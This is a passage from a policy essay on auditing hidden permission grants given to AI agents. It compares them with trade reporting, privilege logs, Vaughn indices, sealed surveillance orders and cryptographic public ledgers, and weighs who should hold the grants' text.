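Readers can compare the CFTC's overall totals with the number of open contracts that the exchanges publish, but they have to trust the CFTC to divide those totals correctly among categories. The totals also depend on every broker's report. In early 2023, a ransomware attack on ION, a trading software supplier, prevented some brokers from filing on time, and the CFTC had to postpone its weekly reports.

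### How well does the comparison fit agents?

Trades are easy to report because each has a security with a standard code, a price and a quantity, so a regulator can add them together. Permission to move a dialysis appointment has none of these, and adding it to permission to export a customer file would be meaningless. Payment mandates are the permissions most like trades, since they contain amounts, payees and dates. A supervisor could collect them in much the same way as trades, once everyone agrees on the units for amounts, such as dollars or cents.

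Firms that report trades can also lose their licences, yet they still make many mistakes. In 2019 the FCA fined Goldman Sachs's London business £34.3 million for errors in about 220 million transaction reports over nearly ten years. Few people outside the firm and the regulator could have noticed, because the reports were confidential. If one of the world's most closely supervised banks can misreport for that long, a small company that runs a few agents is unlikely to do better without automatic checks. Matching the two sides' reports of a transaction would catch some errors, and a commitment in each report would show whether both sides meant the same grant.

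The reports also have no obvious recipient. The SEC and the CFTC have staff who know their markets, and legal powers over the firms in them. But an agent might buy a plane ticket, move savings and request a medical record in one afternoon, which would concern three regulators. A single authority that collected all of this would come close to the general surveillance that critics of the audit trail fear, and its data would be much more intimate.

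Reports to financial regulators mostly record what somebody did, who did it and when. They seldom include the limits on what was allowed, because the regulator can ask the firm for those. A hidden grant sets the limits but contains no evidence of what the agent did. An outside checker needs both and has to be able to match them. MiFIR's algorithm fields show that one identifier in the report can be enough for this, since it leads a regulator to the right program as long as the firm has kept the file on it.

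It is probably most practical to start with firms that already report. In its expectations of November 2026, the FCA already asks financial firms to work out what a customer's agent may do, so a bank could include an agent identifier and a commitment in its records of the payments that agents order. The FCA could then total an agent's payments at several banks and ask for the grant if the figures looked wrong. But it would learn nothing about the export of the retailer's 48,000 customer records, because no bank took part in it.

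## What does the handling of privileged communications show?

Financial regulators can read the reports they receive, but in a lawsuit the law sometimes lets one side refuse to show a document to its opponent. American courts have developed ways to test such refusals. These tests are useful for hidden grants because the opponent has to challenge a text it hasn't read, much like an auditor who has only a commitment.

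### What the privilege covers

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep conversations with a lawyer secret. Judge Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, lists the three conditions his court applies. The communication must be between a client and a lawyer, it must be confidential and stay confidential, and its purpose must be to get or give legal advice. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Zolin* (1989) explains that the privilege exists because lawyers can't advise well unless clients tell them everything, including past wrongdoing. A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material that lawyers and their helpers prepare for a lawsuit.

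The privilege covers communications but not the underlying facts. If the retailer's operations director tells a lawyer that an agent exported 48,000 customer records at 02:10, an opponent can ask the director when the export took place, but not what the director told the lawyer.

### Describing a document without showing it

Suppose the printer that sued over its unpaid invoice asks the retailer for every document about the catalogue. The retailer may hold back privileged ones, but Rule 26(b)(5)(A) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires it to say so. It must also describe them well enough to "enable other parties to assess the claim", in the wording quoted by the law firm Finnegan. Lawyers usually do this with a privilege log, a list of the withheld documents, although Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025) notes that the rules don't strictly demand one. A typical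 line might be:

*No. 114. 3 March 2026. Email from operations director to in-house lawyer, copied to nine marketing staff. Request for legal advice on data-sharing terms. Attorney-client privilege.*

The printer's lawyers can't read the email, but they can ask why nine marketing staff needed to see a request for legal advice. If the retailer still withholds the email, they can take entry 114 to the judge. The retailer can lose the privilege altogether if its log is late or too vague, according to Berman (2026), in *December 2025 Privilege Protection Amendments to Fed.R.Civ.P. 16 and 26*.

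Those amendments, in force since 1 December 2025, require the two sides to discuss at the outset how and when they will describe what they withhold. The judge can then put the method into an order. The drafting committee was worried about logs that arrive just before the deadline for gathering evidence, leaving little time to challenge them. It recommended handing over documents and descriptions in stages. The rule still doesn't specify what a log must contain. Berman counts at least five types, including categorical logs, which describe a whole group of documents at once.

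Federal agencies have to be more precise when somebody sues them for records under the Freedom of Information Act. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, wanted the government's evaluations of how agencies managed their staff. The government refused to release any part of them, citing three exemptions with little more than an official's opinion that they applied. In *Vaughn v. Rosen*, Judge Wilkey (1973) pointed out that Vaughn couldn't dispute a description of papers he had never seen, and that an agency lost very little by claiming exemptions too broadly. The court told the government to divide the documents into parts and justify each refusal separately. Lawyers call the resulting list a Vaughn index. Agencies don't have to prepare one outside litigation, according to FOIA Wiki's *Vaughn Indices*.

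The Vaughn index is the better model for permission grants, because only some entries in a grant should be secret. The price limit in the battery manufacturer's grant is probably a trade secret, but the expiry date almost certainly isn't. A single line reading "grant withheld, trade secret" would hide both.

### When a judge reads the document

If the description doesn't settle the dispute, a judge can read the document privately to decide whether it may stay secret. The document remains privileged during this process, which is called in camera review.

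Judges use this method to apply an exception to the privilege. The privilege protects a client who asks a lawyer about past wrongdoing, but not one who seeks help with a future crime or fraud. If the company whose pricing agent exchanges planned prices with a competitor asks a lawyer what fine it faces for last year's exchanges, the conversation is privileged. If it asks how to word the next grant so that the exchanges look routine, the privilege doesn't apply. An opponent can seldom prove which question the company asked without access to the conversation.

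The U.S. Supreme Court faced this problem in *Zolin*. The Internal Revenue Service was investigating the tax returns of L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of the Church of Scientology, and wanted two tapes of conversations with lawyers. It already had partial transcripts from a confidential source. A lower court had ruled that proof of a crime must come from evidence independent of the conversations, which excluded the transcripts. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and set a two-step test:

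1. The opponent presents facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe, in good faith, that a private reading may reveal evidence of a crime or fraud. Any lawfully obtained evidence will do, unless a court has found that it is itself privileged.
2. The judge decides whether to read the material, considering how much there is, how important it is to the case, and how likely it is to prove the crime or fraud.

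The first step is deliberately easy because a private reading intrudes less than disclosure to the other side. But the Court did not want opponents to use judges for "groundless fishing expeditions".

The same test could work for hidden grants. Entries that an agent has already shown to a shop or a bank could be used like the partial transcripts in *Zolin*. Suppose the competitor's records show that the pricing agent sent it a message every Thursday, and that both companies raised their prices every Friday. An investigator would then have good reason to ask a judge to open the grant. It wouldn't be enough that a company hides its grants, since it may have honest reasons to do so.

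### Letting prosecutors' colleagues sort the files

When investigators seize a computer, they get privileged and ordinary files together. The US Justice Department often has a filter team of prosecutors and agents who aren't working on the case review the files first. The team removes the privileged files and passes the rest to the investigators.

Judge King (2019), in *In re Search Warrant Issued June 13, 2019*, describes how this went wrong at a law firm in Baltimore. Agents suspected one of its partners of obstructing an investigation into a client. They copied the partner's whole mailbox of about 52,000 emails, although only 116 were to or from the client or mentioned the client's surname. Many of the others concerned the firm's other clients, some of whom the same prosecutors' office was investigating or prosecuting for unrelated crimes. The filter team came from that office's other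 branch, in Greenbelt. The original rules let the team send investigators any files it decided weren't privileged, without asking the firm or a judge.

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, stopped the review. It held that only a court may decide a dispute over privilege, and that the executive branch had an interest in the outcome. It also objected that a magistrate judge had approved the team before the search, without hearing from the firm or knowing what the agents would seize. In another recent Maryland case, a filter team had already given prosecutors thousands of potentially privileged documents. The Fourth Circuit assigned the sorting to the magistrate judge instead.

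Not all other courts have gone that far. In 2021 the Eleventh Circuit accepted a filter team whose rules gave the privilege holders the first chance to review the files. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2022) described the law on filter teams as still evolving.

A regulator that seized an AI agent provider's server would have a similar problem. The server might hold grants from thousands of customers when only one is under investigation. The Baltimore firm had asked the government to copy only emails that matched the client's name or other relevant search terms. The government replied that search terms would reveal what it was looking for and could miss relevant messages. Grants are easier to search than emails because each has an identifier for the agent and the principal. The regulator could take only the retailer's grants and leave the rest unread, though it would miss any grant the retailer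 had issued under another company's name.

### How often do companies claim too much?

There is little good evidence on how many privilege claims are wrong. The most striking figure comes from an article published by the Federal Bar Association (2015), which reports that judges at conferences have estimated that only about 10 percent of logged documents are really privileged. It is also the weakest figure, because it is based on the judges' remarks rather than a count.

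A random sample provides a firmer number, but it measures the search terms used to flag documents as possibly privileged, not the claims that lawyers make after reading them. eDiscovery Law's *Special Master Analyzes Privilege Search Terms, Addresses Objection that they were Overbroad* (2013) describes a case in which a special master, an outside expert appointed by the court, reviewed a sample of flagged documents with a few assistants. They found that 68.9 percent weren't privileged, and the more general search terms did worse. A company that withheld everything its software flagged could therefore withhold many documents that aren't privileged.

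In its dispute with Apple, Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, wanted documents about how Apple had responded to a court order on its app store. By December 2024 Apple had handed over 95,000 documents and withheld 57,000, RTÉ reported, and it said a substantial number of those withheld were privileged. Apple withdrew 42 percent of its privilege claims after a magistrate judge objected, according to Best Law Firms' *General Counsel Warn Apple Ruling Threatens Attorney-Client Privilege*.

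The trial court also found that Apple's errors only "flow[ed] in one direction", and Apple lost its appeal on this point, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. That is more damaging than the 42 percent, since careless reviewers should sometimes release privileged documents by mistake as well as withhold ordinary ones. The court made Apple pay the full cost of the special masters' review, according to Cravath, Epic's law firm. A similar penalty for unjustified secrecy would give companies a reason to stop hiding grants that don't need to be secret.

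Logs can also mislead without containing a false claim. *In Re Vioxx Products Liability Litigation* (Judge Fallon, 2007) dealt with lawsuits over a painkiller that the drug company Merck had taken off the market. Merck withheld about 30,000 documents as privileged. Its log often listed a whole email thread as one message, although employees might have exchanged ten or more messages before a lawyer joined. The plaintiffs couldn't challenge messages they didn't know about. Similarly, if a company logged a delegation chain as one grant, an outsider couldn't see how many agents had received authority.

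All these examples come from disputes serious enough to reach a judge, so they probably overstate the error rate in ordinary cases. But a company that hides its grants would have the same incentive to claim too much confidentiality, and fewer people could notice.

### Would a grant be privileged?

A permission grant will rarely be privileged, because it is an instruction to act, not a request for legal advice. When the retailer signs a grant that lets an agent send customer records to a printer, the signature creates the authority. The retailer is telling the agent and the services it uses what the agent may do, and none of them is the retailer's lawyer. Encryption would keep the grant confidential, but confidentiality is only one of the three conditions for privilege.

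A lawyer's involvement doesn't usually change this. Fallon quotes an earlier case in which an in-house lawyer at a financial company gathered facts to decide whether it should pay out on a letter of credit. Her emails weren't privileged, because she was doing what any business executive would do. A general counsel who sets an agent's spending limit is in much the same position. Sending a grant to the legal department afterwards wouldn't protect it either, since an unprivileged document doesn't become privileged when a client gives it to a lawyer.

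Legal advice about a grant is treated differently from the grant. If the retailer asks its lawyer whether the printer may receive purchase histories, the question and the answer are privileged. If the lawyer writes comments on a draft grant, the retailer can probably withhold the comments but not the grant itself. The special master in the Vioxx case treated lawyers' comments on Merck's ordinary business documents this way.

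A law firm's grants to its own agents come closest to an exception. If a firm tells an agent to search one company's filings before a lawsuit, the grant may reveal the lawyers' strategy, which the work-product doctrine protects, or a client whose identity is confidential.

What people tell an AI system directly is also hard to keep from a court, as *Heppner* shows. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after learning that he was the target of a federal investigation. His lawyers had not suggested this, but he later shared the reports' contents with them. The FBI found about 31 such documents when it searched his home. His lawyers listed them on a privilege log, and the government agreed not to read them until the judge had ruled.

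Judge Rakoff ruled on 10 February 2026 that Heppner's conversations with Claude weren't protected, and gave his reasons a week later. Attorney-client privilege didn't cover them because Claude isn't a lawyer. The conversations also weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train its models on them and disclose them to others, including regulators. Whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice was a closer question, but his lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude. If they had, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent, as an outside expert can. The work-product doctrine didn't apply, because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy.

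The law is far from settled. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, issued a week before Rakoff's written opinion, another court protected work product prepared with AI, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*. The same page suggests that courts may treat business versions of AI tools differently if the contract promises confidentiality.

*Heppner* matters for agents mainly because a principal usually explains a task in conversation before signing anything. If the retailer's marketing chief tells a public chatbot why the printer should get the purchase histories, an opponent may be able to obtain that conversation and learn reasons that the grant itself often omits.

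### A log entry for a hidden grant

Although grants are seldom privileged, a log in the same style could tell outsiders what a company is hiding. The retailer's entry for the catalogue export might look like this, with a third column for the questions a checker needs to answer:

| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 87 of 214 | Completeness, but only within this list |
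| Date signed | Monday 2 November 2026, 16:20 | Existence |
| Commitment | 7f3a…c2, entry 1,204,118 in a public transparency log | Existence |
| Issuer and status | Signed by the retailer's login system, not revoked at 02:10 on 3 November | Validity |
| Approved by | Head of marketing | Responsibility |
| Agent and recipient | Catalogue agent, sending to a printing company | Responsibility |
| Subject | Monthly transfer of customer data for the printed catalogue | Merit, but only enough to raise questions |
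| Withheld: size limit and permitted hours | Security | None |
| Withheld: terms on later use of the data | Trade secret | None |
| Full text | With the retailer's legal department until November 2031 | None, but a court knows whom to order |

A checker can use this entry to establish fairly well that the grant exists and who is responsible for it, and also whether it is valid if the checker can verify the signature and status. The entry doesn't show whether the export was within the grant's scope, though the retailer could attach a zero-knowledge proof that it was. It also can't show whether there is a 215th grant.

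The line about later use of the data shows why each withheld part needs its own entry. An auditor who reads it learns of terms such as the "product research" clause and can challenge the claim that they are a trade secret. Even if they are, trade secret privilege isn't absolute, so an American court can order the retailer to disclose the terms under a confidentiality order.

Tampering is easier to detect with this log than with a lawyer's, because a changed grant would no longer match its commitment. A party that lists an ordinary email could alter it before a judge sees it. But the commitment doesn't show that the description is honest. The retailer could write "for the printed catalogue" beside a grant that also lets the printer sell the data. Selective disclosure would reduce this risk. If the retailer disclosed the date, the agent and the recipient from the signed grant, the checker would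 have to trust the retailer's wording only for the subject and the reasons for secrecy.

### Judges can't read a million grants

The Vioxx case shows how slow review can be. Merck sent Judge Fallon 81 boxes with nearly 500,000 pages in no useful order. He spent April 2006 going through them document by document. The appeals court found this review inadequate and suggested that he or someone he appointed re-examine 2,000 representative documents. Merck chose the 2,000, and the plaintiffs added about 600 that they needed urgently.

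A special master and a lawyer who assisted him took just over two months to review the 2,600 documents, examining some three or four times. At that pace, reviewing a million grants would take about 70 years. Merck had until September 2007 to hand over the last of the unprivileged documents, more than two years after its first log. By contrast, Rakoff ruled on Heppner's 31 documents four days after the government's written request.

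Courts sometimes refuse to do such a review. In *Affinity Credit Union v. Apple*, the plaintiffs made general objections to tens of thousands of log entries and asked for a special master to test them privately. The court said it didn't have the resources to resolve a dispute of that size in time.

Sampling would help, as long as the company under scrutiny doesn't choose the sample. Merck's selection worked partly because the plaintiffs accepted the process and could add documents of their own. For hidden grants, a checker could draw entries from the log at random and ask a judge to read only those, plus any others where there is specific evidence of wrongdoing.

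Grants should also take less time to read than emails, because companies will write most of them from templates. If a retailer's million grants come from 40 templates, a special master could read the templates and use a program to find every grant that departs from them. The program would need access to the grants' full text, so someone would have to decide whose computer it runs on. None of this would be quick enough to stop a suspicious export in progress.

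## What does the practice of sealing court records show?

Anyone may read American court files unless a judge finds a reason for secrecy, so whoever wants to seal a record has to justify it. By contrast, the public has no claim to see a privileged document that a lawyer withholds from the other side.

### Open unless a judge finds a reason

The U.S. Supreme Court recognised a general right to inspect and copy court records in *Nixon v. Warner Communications* (1978). It held that the right isn't absolute and that trial judges should weigh it against other interests in each case. Broadcasters had relied on this right when they asked for copies of the White House tapes that prosecutors had played at a Watergate trial. The Court refused their request because Congress had already created another way for the public to get the tapes.

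*Press-Enterprise II* (1986) applied a stronger right of access, under the First Amendment, to a preliminary hearing. A California judge had closed a 41-day hearing for a nurse accused of murdering 12 patients, then kept the transcript secret. To decide whether the right applied, the Supreme Court asked whether such hearings had traditionally been open and whether openness helped them work. Midpage's *In re Leopold* notes in its summary of this test that some processes need secrecy; grand juries are the usual example. Where the right applies, a judge must make specific findings before closing anything and close no more than necessary.

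In *Lugosch v. Pyramid Co. of Onondaga* (2006), newspapers wanted sealed papers from a lawsuit in which several partners accused their company and its founder of defrauding them. The defendants had filed the papers to win the case without a trial. The trial judge thought it too early to decide about access, but the Second Circuit held that such papers are presumptively open as soon as a party files them. Sealing them requires "specific, on-the-record findings that higher values necessitate a narrowly tailored sealing", as quoted in *Court ordered to review sealed records request* from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives journalists legal help. In 2019 the Second Circuit threw out sealing orders in a defamation suit against Ghislaine Maxwell because the trial judge hadn't reviewed the documents individually.

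These rules could apply to an agent's permission grant. Suppose the retailer answers the printer's lawsuit by asking for judgment without a trial, and files the grant to show that its agent had no authority to order the work. The grant would then be presumed open to the public. The retailer could ask to hide the permitted hours for security reasons, but the judge would read the full text and would probably require a public copy with only those lines blacked out. If the retailer had only given the grant to the printer's lawyers, the public would usually have had no presumptive right to see it.

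### A permission grant for surveillance

A sealed surveillance order is the court record most like a hidden grant. A judge permits the police to obtain data about someone, and a phone or internet company reads the order and supplies the data. The judge is in effect the issuer of the grant, and the company is the relying party. Often nobody tells the target, who may never learn that the order exists.

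Most of these orders fall under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. In *Gagged, Sealed & Delivered*, Smith (2012) explains that the Act's secrecy rules vary by type of order. Stephen Smith was then a federal magistrate judge in Houston, and his job included approving such orders.

| Order | What the police get | Sealing | Notice to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap | The content of calls and messages as people send them | Automatic, and a judge may disclose the order only for good cause | Within 90 days after the surveillance ends, unless a judge postpones it |
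| Pen register | Who contacted whom and when, without the content | Automatic, until the court orders otherwise | Not required |
| Order for stored data | Customer records and some stored messages | The law doesn't require it | Required only for some message content, and a judge may delay it |

The rules for stored data look the most open, but prosecutors in many districts avoid them by requesting stored data and a pen register in one application. Pen register orders are sealed automatically, so the combined order is sealed too.

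### Counting orders that nobody can see

When Smith wrote, no public record showed how many secret surveillance orders federal judges issued. He started from a study by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, of cases filed in 2006. It found 23,298 completely sealed cases among the 121,254 on the two dockets where surveillance orders usually appear. But the study counted a case as open if the public could see any information beyond its number, even if every document in it was secret. Smith wanted to count the sealed orders, so he made his own estimate:

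1. Some of the sealed cases weren't in the courts' online system at all. Using the study's percentages, he put these at 9,330.
2. For the remaining cases on the magistrate judges' docket, his staff checked public docket sheets in three districts. The orders were secret in 47 percent of cases in Houston, 40 percent in New Jersey and 47 percent in southern Florida. He applied the lowest figure nationwide and got 36,494.
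3. On the docket for miscellaneous cases, the share in Houston was 24 percent, which gave another 4,965 nationwide.
4. The total was 50,789 sealed orders. In Houston, more than 60 percent of the sealed magistrate cases concerned electronic surveillance, so he took 60 percent of the total and arrived at 30,473.

Smith calls his figures tentative, and the last step is the weakest because it assumes that the whole country resembles Houston. If the share elsewhere were 40 percent, the total would be about 20,000. That is still about twenty times the yearly caseload he gives for the court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents, which is much better known for its secrecy. His estimate also leaves out state courts.

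### Seals that never expire

Judges usually seal a surveillance order "until further order of the court", but they seldom issue one. From 1995 to 2007, magistrate judges in Houston issued 3,886 surveillance orders with this wording. In 2008, 99.8 percent were still secret, so judges had unsealed about eight. Once the investigations ended, no one had a reason to bring the other orders back to a judge, so they stayed secret even though nobody had decided that they needed permanent secrecy.

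Smith began sealing his own orders for 180 days and let prosecutors apply for more time. He told the blog Grits for Breakfast (2013) that very few orders, if any, needed secrecy for more than a year. His deadline requires the prosecutor to ask the court to keep an order secret. Under the usual wording, an outsider must ask the court to unseal an order they probably don't know about.

Permanent secrecy also keeps mistakes from reaching a higher court. The target can't appeal an order they don't know about. The company could, but its own privacy isn't at stake and the government pays most of its costs. If a judge refuses an order, the government can appeal, but it may prefer to try another judge rather than risk a ruling that binds all of them. According to Smith, no appeals court considered the legal standard for tracking mobile phones until 2010, although magistrate judges had been approving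 tens of thousands of such orders a year.

Secrecy is even harder to challenge when the docket itself is hidden. Newspapers faced this problem when they sued over some 10,000 secret cases in Connecticut, according to the Reporters Committee. The trial judge wanted them to sue whoever had sealed each case, but only the sealed dockets could show who that was. Outsiders also didn't know whether a judge had ordered the secrecy or court staff had imposed it out of habit.

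### Does unsealing take too much work?

In 2013 the journalist Jason Leopold asked the federal trial court in Washington to unseal surveillance records from closed investigations. The Reporters Committee later joined him, and they agreed to leave out information that would identify the targets. The government released some material, including details from a tenth of the pen register files. The trial court refused most of the rest because preparing it would take too much work. It estimated that extracting the same details from the remaining files would take one person nearly twenty 40-hour weeks.

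The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia reversed this decision in 2020. Judge Garland (2020) held in *In the Matter of the Application of Jason Leopold* that the burden on staff may affect how and when a court releases a record, but not whether it ever does. If workload could justify permanent secrecy, busier courts could keep more records secret. Judge Garland pointed out that five people could finish the twenty weeks of work in four weeks.

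Garland told the trial court to apply the six factors that judges in Washington use for any sealed record:

- the public's need for access
- how far the public has already had access
- whether anyone objects, and who
- the strength of any property or privacy interests
- the possible harm to those who object
- the purpose for which somebody put the document before the court

A judge starts by presuming that stored data orders should be open. Congress removed that presumption for pen register orders by requiring that they be sealed, but the judge must still weigh the factors when somebody asks to lift the seal.

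The trial court then ordered the government to start unsealing records, with the targets' names, phone numbers and email addresses blacked out. A January 2022 standing order set the procedure for later cases, according to the Reporters Committee's *Federal court issues win for public access*.

The ruling hasn't opened surveillance records everywhere. In Minnesota, Chief Judge Schiltz dismissed a similar request in *In re Reporters Comm. for Freedom of Press* because the committee lacked standing, the right to bring the case. Law360's *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox* describes a further limit in Washington itself, where the appeals court held that applications for gag orders on companies must stay secret if they would reveal a grand jury's investigation, even one that closed long ago.

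### Wiretaps stay secret, but the courts count them

A wiretap intrudes more than the other orders because it captures what people say, yet the public knows far more about the number of wiretaps. Under U.S. Code title 18, section 2519, the courts' administrative office must send Congress a full report every June, so the public can learn the figures without any order being unsealed. U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 wiretaps, 873 authorised by federal judges and 862 by state judges. About half of the applications named drugs as the most serious offence. Among wiretaps with cost data, the average cost was $92,963.

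Judges and prosecutors report wiretaps separately, so the administrative office can detect some missing reports. For 2025, it had judges' reports but no matching data from prosecutors for 329 wiretaps, or 19 percent of the total. Some prosecutors may have delayed reporting to avoid endangering an investigation. The office also leaves out reports that fail its quality checks, so the true number of wiretaps is probably higher.

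The totals can also mislead readers who don't know the background. Wiretaps fell by 24 percent in 2025, mostly because the Drug Enforcement Administration reported 416, down from 1,157 the year before. The agency explained that it had cleared a backlog then.

A legal duty to publish doesn't always produce a report. The Justice Department must report on its pen registers every year, but Smith found that it made no separate reports for 2004 to 2008. It issued a combined one in 2010, after a Senate staff member asked.

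### A public ledger of secret orders

Smith proposed a one-page public cover sheet for every surveillance application. A prosecutor would fill in the agency, the kind of data and the length of the seal, along with the suspected crime and the company if the application specified them. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, developed the idea into a system that uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs on a public ledger, a kind of transparency log. If a judge lets the FBI obtain the records of one email account, it works like this:

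1. The judge signs the order, posts a commitment to it on the ledger and adds the date on which the seal expires. The judge can also publish some or all of the cover sheet.
2. The FBI sends its request to the email company. It posts a commitment to the request and a proof that the request matches the judge's order.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and compares the request with the FBI's commitment. It hands over the records, then posts a commitment to them and a proof that they comply with the order.
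4. Anyone can check the proofs immediately. After the seal expires, anyone can ask the court for the order and compare it with the judge's original commitment.

Frankle and colleagues mention that police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor in 2016 on suspicion of forging judges' signatures to eavesdrop on a love interest. The scheme had run for about a year. On the ledger that Frankle and colleagues propose, a forged order wouldn't match any judge's commitment, so the prosecutor couldn't have produced a valid proof.

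The FBI's proof normally points to a particular order, revealing which judge approved the request and when. In a district with few such orders, that could be enough to warn a gang. The FBI can instead prove that its request matches one order in a large group, without revealing which one. Judges can also sign on behalf of their region instead of in their own names.

The system produces national totals without collecting the judges' figures in one place. As a simplified example, suppose one judge has issued 7 orders and another has issued 4. The first judge splits 7 into random numbers that sum to it, such as 52, −81 and 36, and sends one to each of three courts. The second splits 4 into 10, 15 and −21 and does the same. Each court adds the two numbers it receives, which gives 62, −66 and 15, and these add up to 11. The courts learn the total but not either judge's figure, as long as at least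 one court keeps its numbers to itself. The real design uses the twelve regional appeals courts, and it can also count, for example, how many judges issued more than ten orders for data from Google.

### How fast the system ran and whom it trusts

Frankle and colleagues tested their software on a computer with 16 processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. They ran each simulated judge as a separate process with randomly generated figures.

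| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Total for 300 judges who all calculate together | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Total for 1,000 judges through twelve courts | Under 20 seconds |
| Number of judges above a threshold, through twelve courts | Tens of minutes for the larger tests, which reached nearly 250 judges |
| Producing a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking that a request matches one particular order | A few milliseconds |
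| Checking that it matches one of 1,000 orders | Up to 338 milliseconds |

These times would be fast enough for reports published once or twice a year. A real network of courthouses would take longer, because the test had no long-distance connections and the twelve-court timings left out the time the courts took to receive their numbers. The proofs are small, at 287 bytes plus the commitments, but each kind of proof needs a setup ceremony, as with Groth16.

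The proofs that Frankle and colleagues tested can show that the email address in the FBI's request matches the one in the judge's order, but not that the judge had good reason to issue the order.

The design assumes that agencies and companies may cheat, but that courts will record every order and report true figures. It allows for judges who forget to unseal orders and court staff who are curious about other courts. According to the paper, an agency and a company can defeat the system together by posting nothing. A judge might notice the missing entries if prosecutors later used the data at a trial. That wouldn't help people the government never charges, who are the least likely to learn about the surveillance any other way.

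Smith hoped court administrators would embrace the idea, according to *MIT CSAIL's cryptographic system encourages transparency w/public log of data requests* (2018). No court appears to have adopted it.

### What could work for agents' grants

Some courts already publish entries for records they keep secret. One line in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *List of Docket Numbers* shows that on 5 July 2022 the government applied for stored data on one account, in an investigation of wire fraud and other offences. The entry includes a case number and is marked as sealed. Readers can't tell whose account it is, but a journalist could later ask for the file by number. A bare commitment to an agent's grant is less useful because it doesn't show what kind of permission was granted.

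The retailer's log entry for the catalogue grant gives a reason for each part it withholds, but no end date for the secrecy. That date should depend on the reason. A battery manufacturer's product plan needs protection only until the launch. A patient's dialysis should stay private permanently, but the clinic could still release the rest of the grant with her name removed, much as the court in Washington did for surveillance targets. Companies would also find it hard to argue that redaction is too much work, since selective disclosure lets a program hide individual entries.

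Published totals would help address the risk that savings apps could drain a bank's deposits in an afternoon. Twenty companies could use the courts' method to calculate how many of their customers' grants let an app move money for a difference in interest rates of less than 0.25 percentage points, without showing one another their own figures. They would have to release the totals infrequently, because if the count rose by one on the day a company signed a new customer, competitors could guess what that customer's grant allowed. Any company could also enter a false number, so a regulator would need to compare some of the figures with the grants behind them.

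Notice to the people affected is harder to copy. The wiretap law gives a right to notice to the target but not to the other people on the call, and the 48,000 customers in the retailer's export are more like those other people. The retailer could tell them that an agent had sent their details to a printing company under grant number 87. They could then complain without seeing the grant's size limit or permitted hours. A camera seller who has dealt with a buyer's agent has a much weaker claim to notice, since learning the buyer's old price ceiling would mainly help the seller in the next negotiation.

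### A grant usually has no judge

Courts can insist on openness because judges exercise public power. A company that lets an agent buy battery cells is making a private decision, and the law doesn't presume that outsiders may read the grant. It shouldn't, because that presumption would let anyone who was curious read the dialysis patient's grant. The comparison with courts fits public bodies better. If a city lets an agent cancel parking fines, residents have a good argument for seeing the agent's limits, and freedom-of-information law may give them a way to request them.

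No independent person reviews a private grant before it takes effect, either. A judge who approves surveillance has read the application and can refuse it, while an employer's login system issues a grant as soon as the company's own rules allow it. The company can also keep the grant secret past the original date without having to persuade anyone.

On the surveillance ledger, a dishonest agency gets caught because an honest judge has already recorded what the agency was allowed to do. But if the retailer both writes the grant and posts the commitment, it can authorise the sale of its customers' data to a broker, and every proof that the agent stayed within the grant will still be valid.

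## Who should be able to open a hidden grant?

If a retailer's hidden grant lets an agent sell customer data to a broker, someone outside the retailer has to read the grant to find out. That requires a custodian, a party who can open the grant. A custodian can also leak the text, lose it or refuse to produce it, so the choice of custodian matters as much to the principal as to the investigator.

### Five places to keep the text

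Suppose a data protection authority wants to read the retailer's catalogue grant. The table compares five ways to allow this, with rough estimates of how fast each one is.

| Arrangement | Who must cooperate | Likely speed | What a breach exposes | If the custodian disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer keeps the text and produces it on legal demand | The issuer, or a court that can compel it | Days, or months if the issuer objects | One issuer's grants | The text is lost unless somebody has a backup |
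| The regulator holds a copy | Nobody outside the regulator | Minutes | Grants from every company that reports to it | The issuer still has the original |
| An independent escrow company holds a copy | The escrow company | Hours to days | Grants from all its clients | The issuer still has the original |
| The issuer encrypts the grant to an auditor as well as to the relying party | Nobody, once the auditor has its copy | Minutes | Every copy the thief can find that the auditor's key opens | The relying party can still read its own copy |
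| Several bodies hold pieces of a key | Enough of them, such as three of five | Hours to days | Nothing, unless the thief gets enough pieces | The others can open the grant if enough remain |

If the retailer, as issuer, keeps the text, it learns which grant interests the authority before handing it over. An altered text wouldn't match the retailer's commitment, but the retailer could claim to have lost the file. Hasbini, whose design retrieves texts through the issuer, calls this a single point of failure. The issuer might go bankrupt, lose its grants to ransomware or have to delete them under the GDPR's right to erasure. A legal duty to keep grants, with a penalty for missing ones, would discourage issuers from hiding or destroying grants but wouldn't help after a bankruptcy.

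A regulator that holds its own copies of grants can read one without alerting anyone. This matters when a company has told its pricing agent to exchange prices with a competitor, because a warning would give both companies time to delete other evidence. Confidentiality duties like those in Article 78 of the EU AI Act bind the regulator's staff, but they don't protect the copies from theft.

An escrow company stores something for others and releases it under agreed conditions. Software customers use them to get a supplier's source code if the supplier fails. For grants, the escrow company should recompute the commitment from each text it receives, because the retailer could otherwise deposit a blank page. The company is also less independent than it looks if the retailer chooses it, pays it and can switch to a rival that asks fewer questions.

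To let an auditor open a grant independently, the issuer encrypts the grant with a random key, then encrypts that short key twice, once for the relying party and once for the auditor. The auditor should try opening a few grants straight away, because the issuer could have encrypted a useless key for it. This method takes little time or computation, but the auditor's private key opens old grants as well as new ones, so one theft can expose years of records.

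### A key in five pieces

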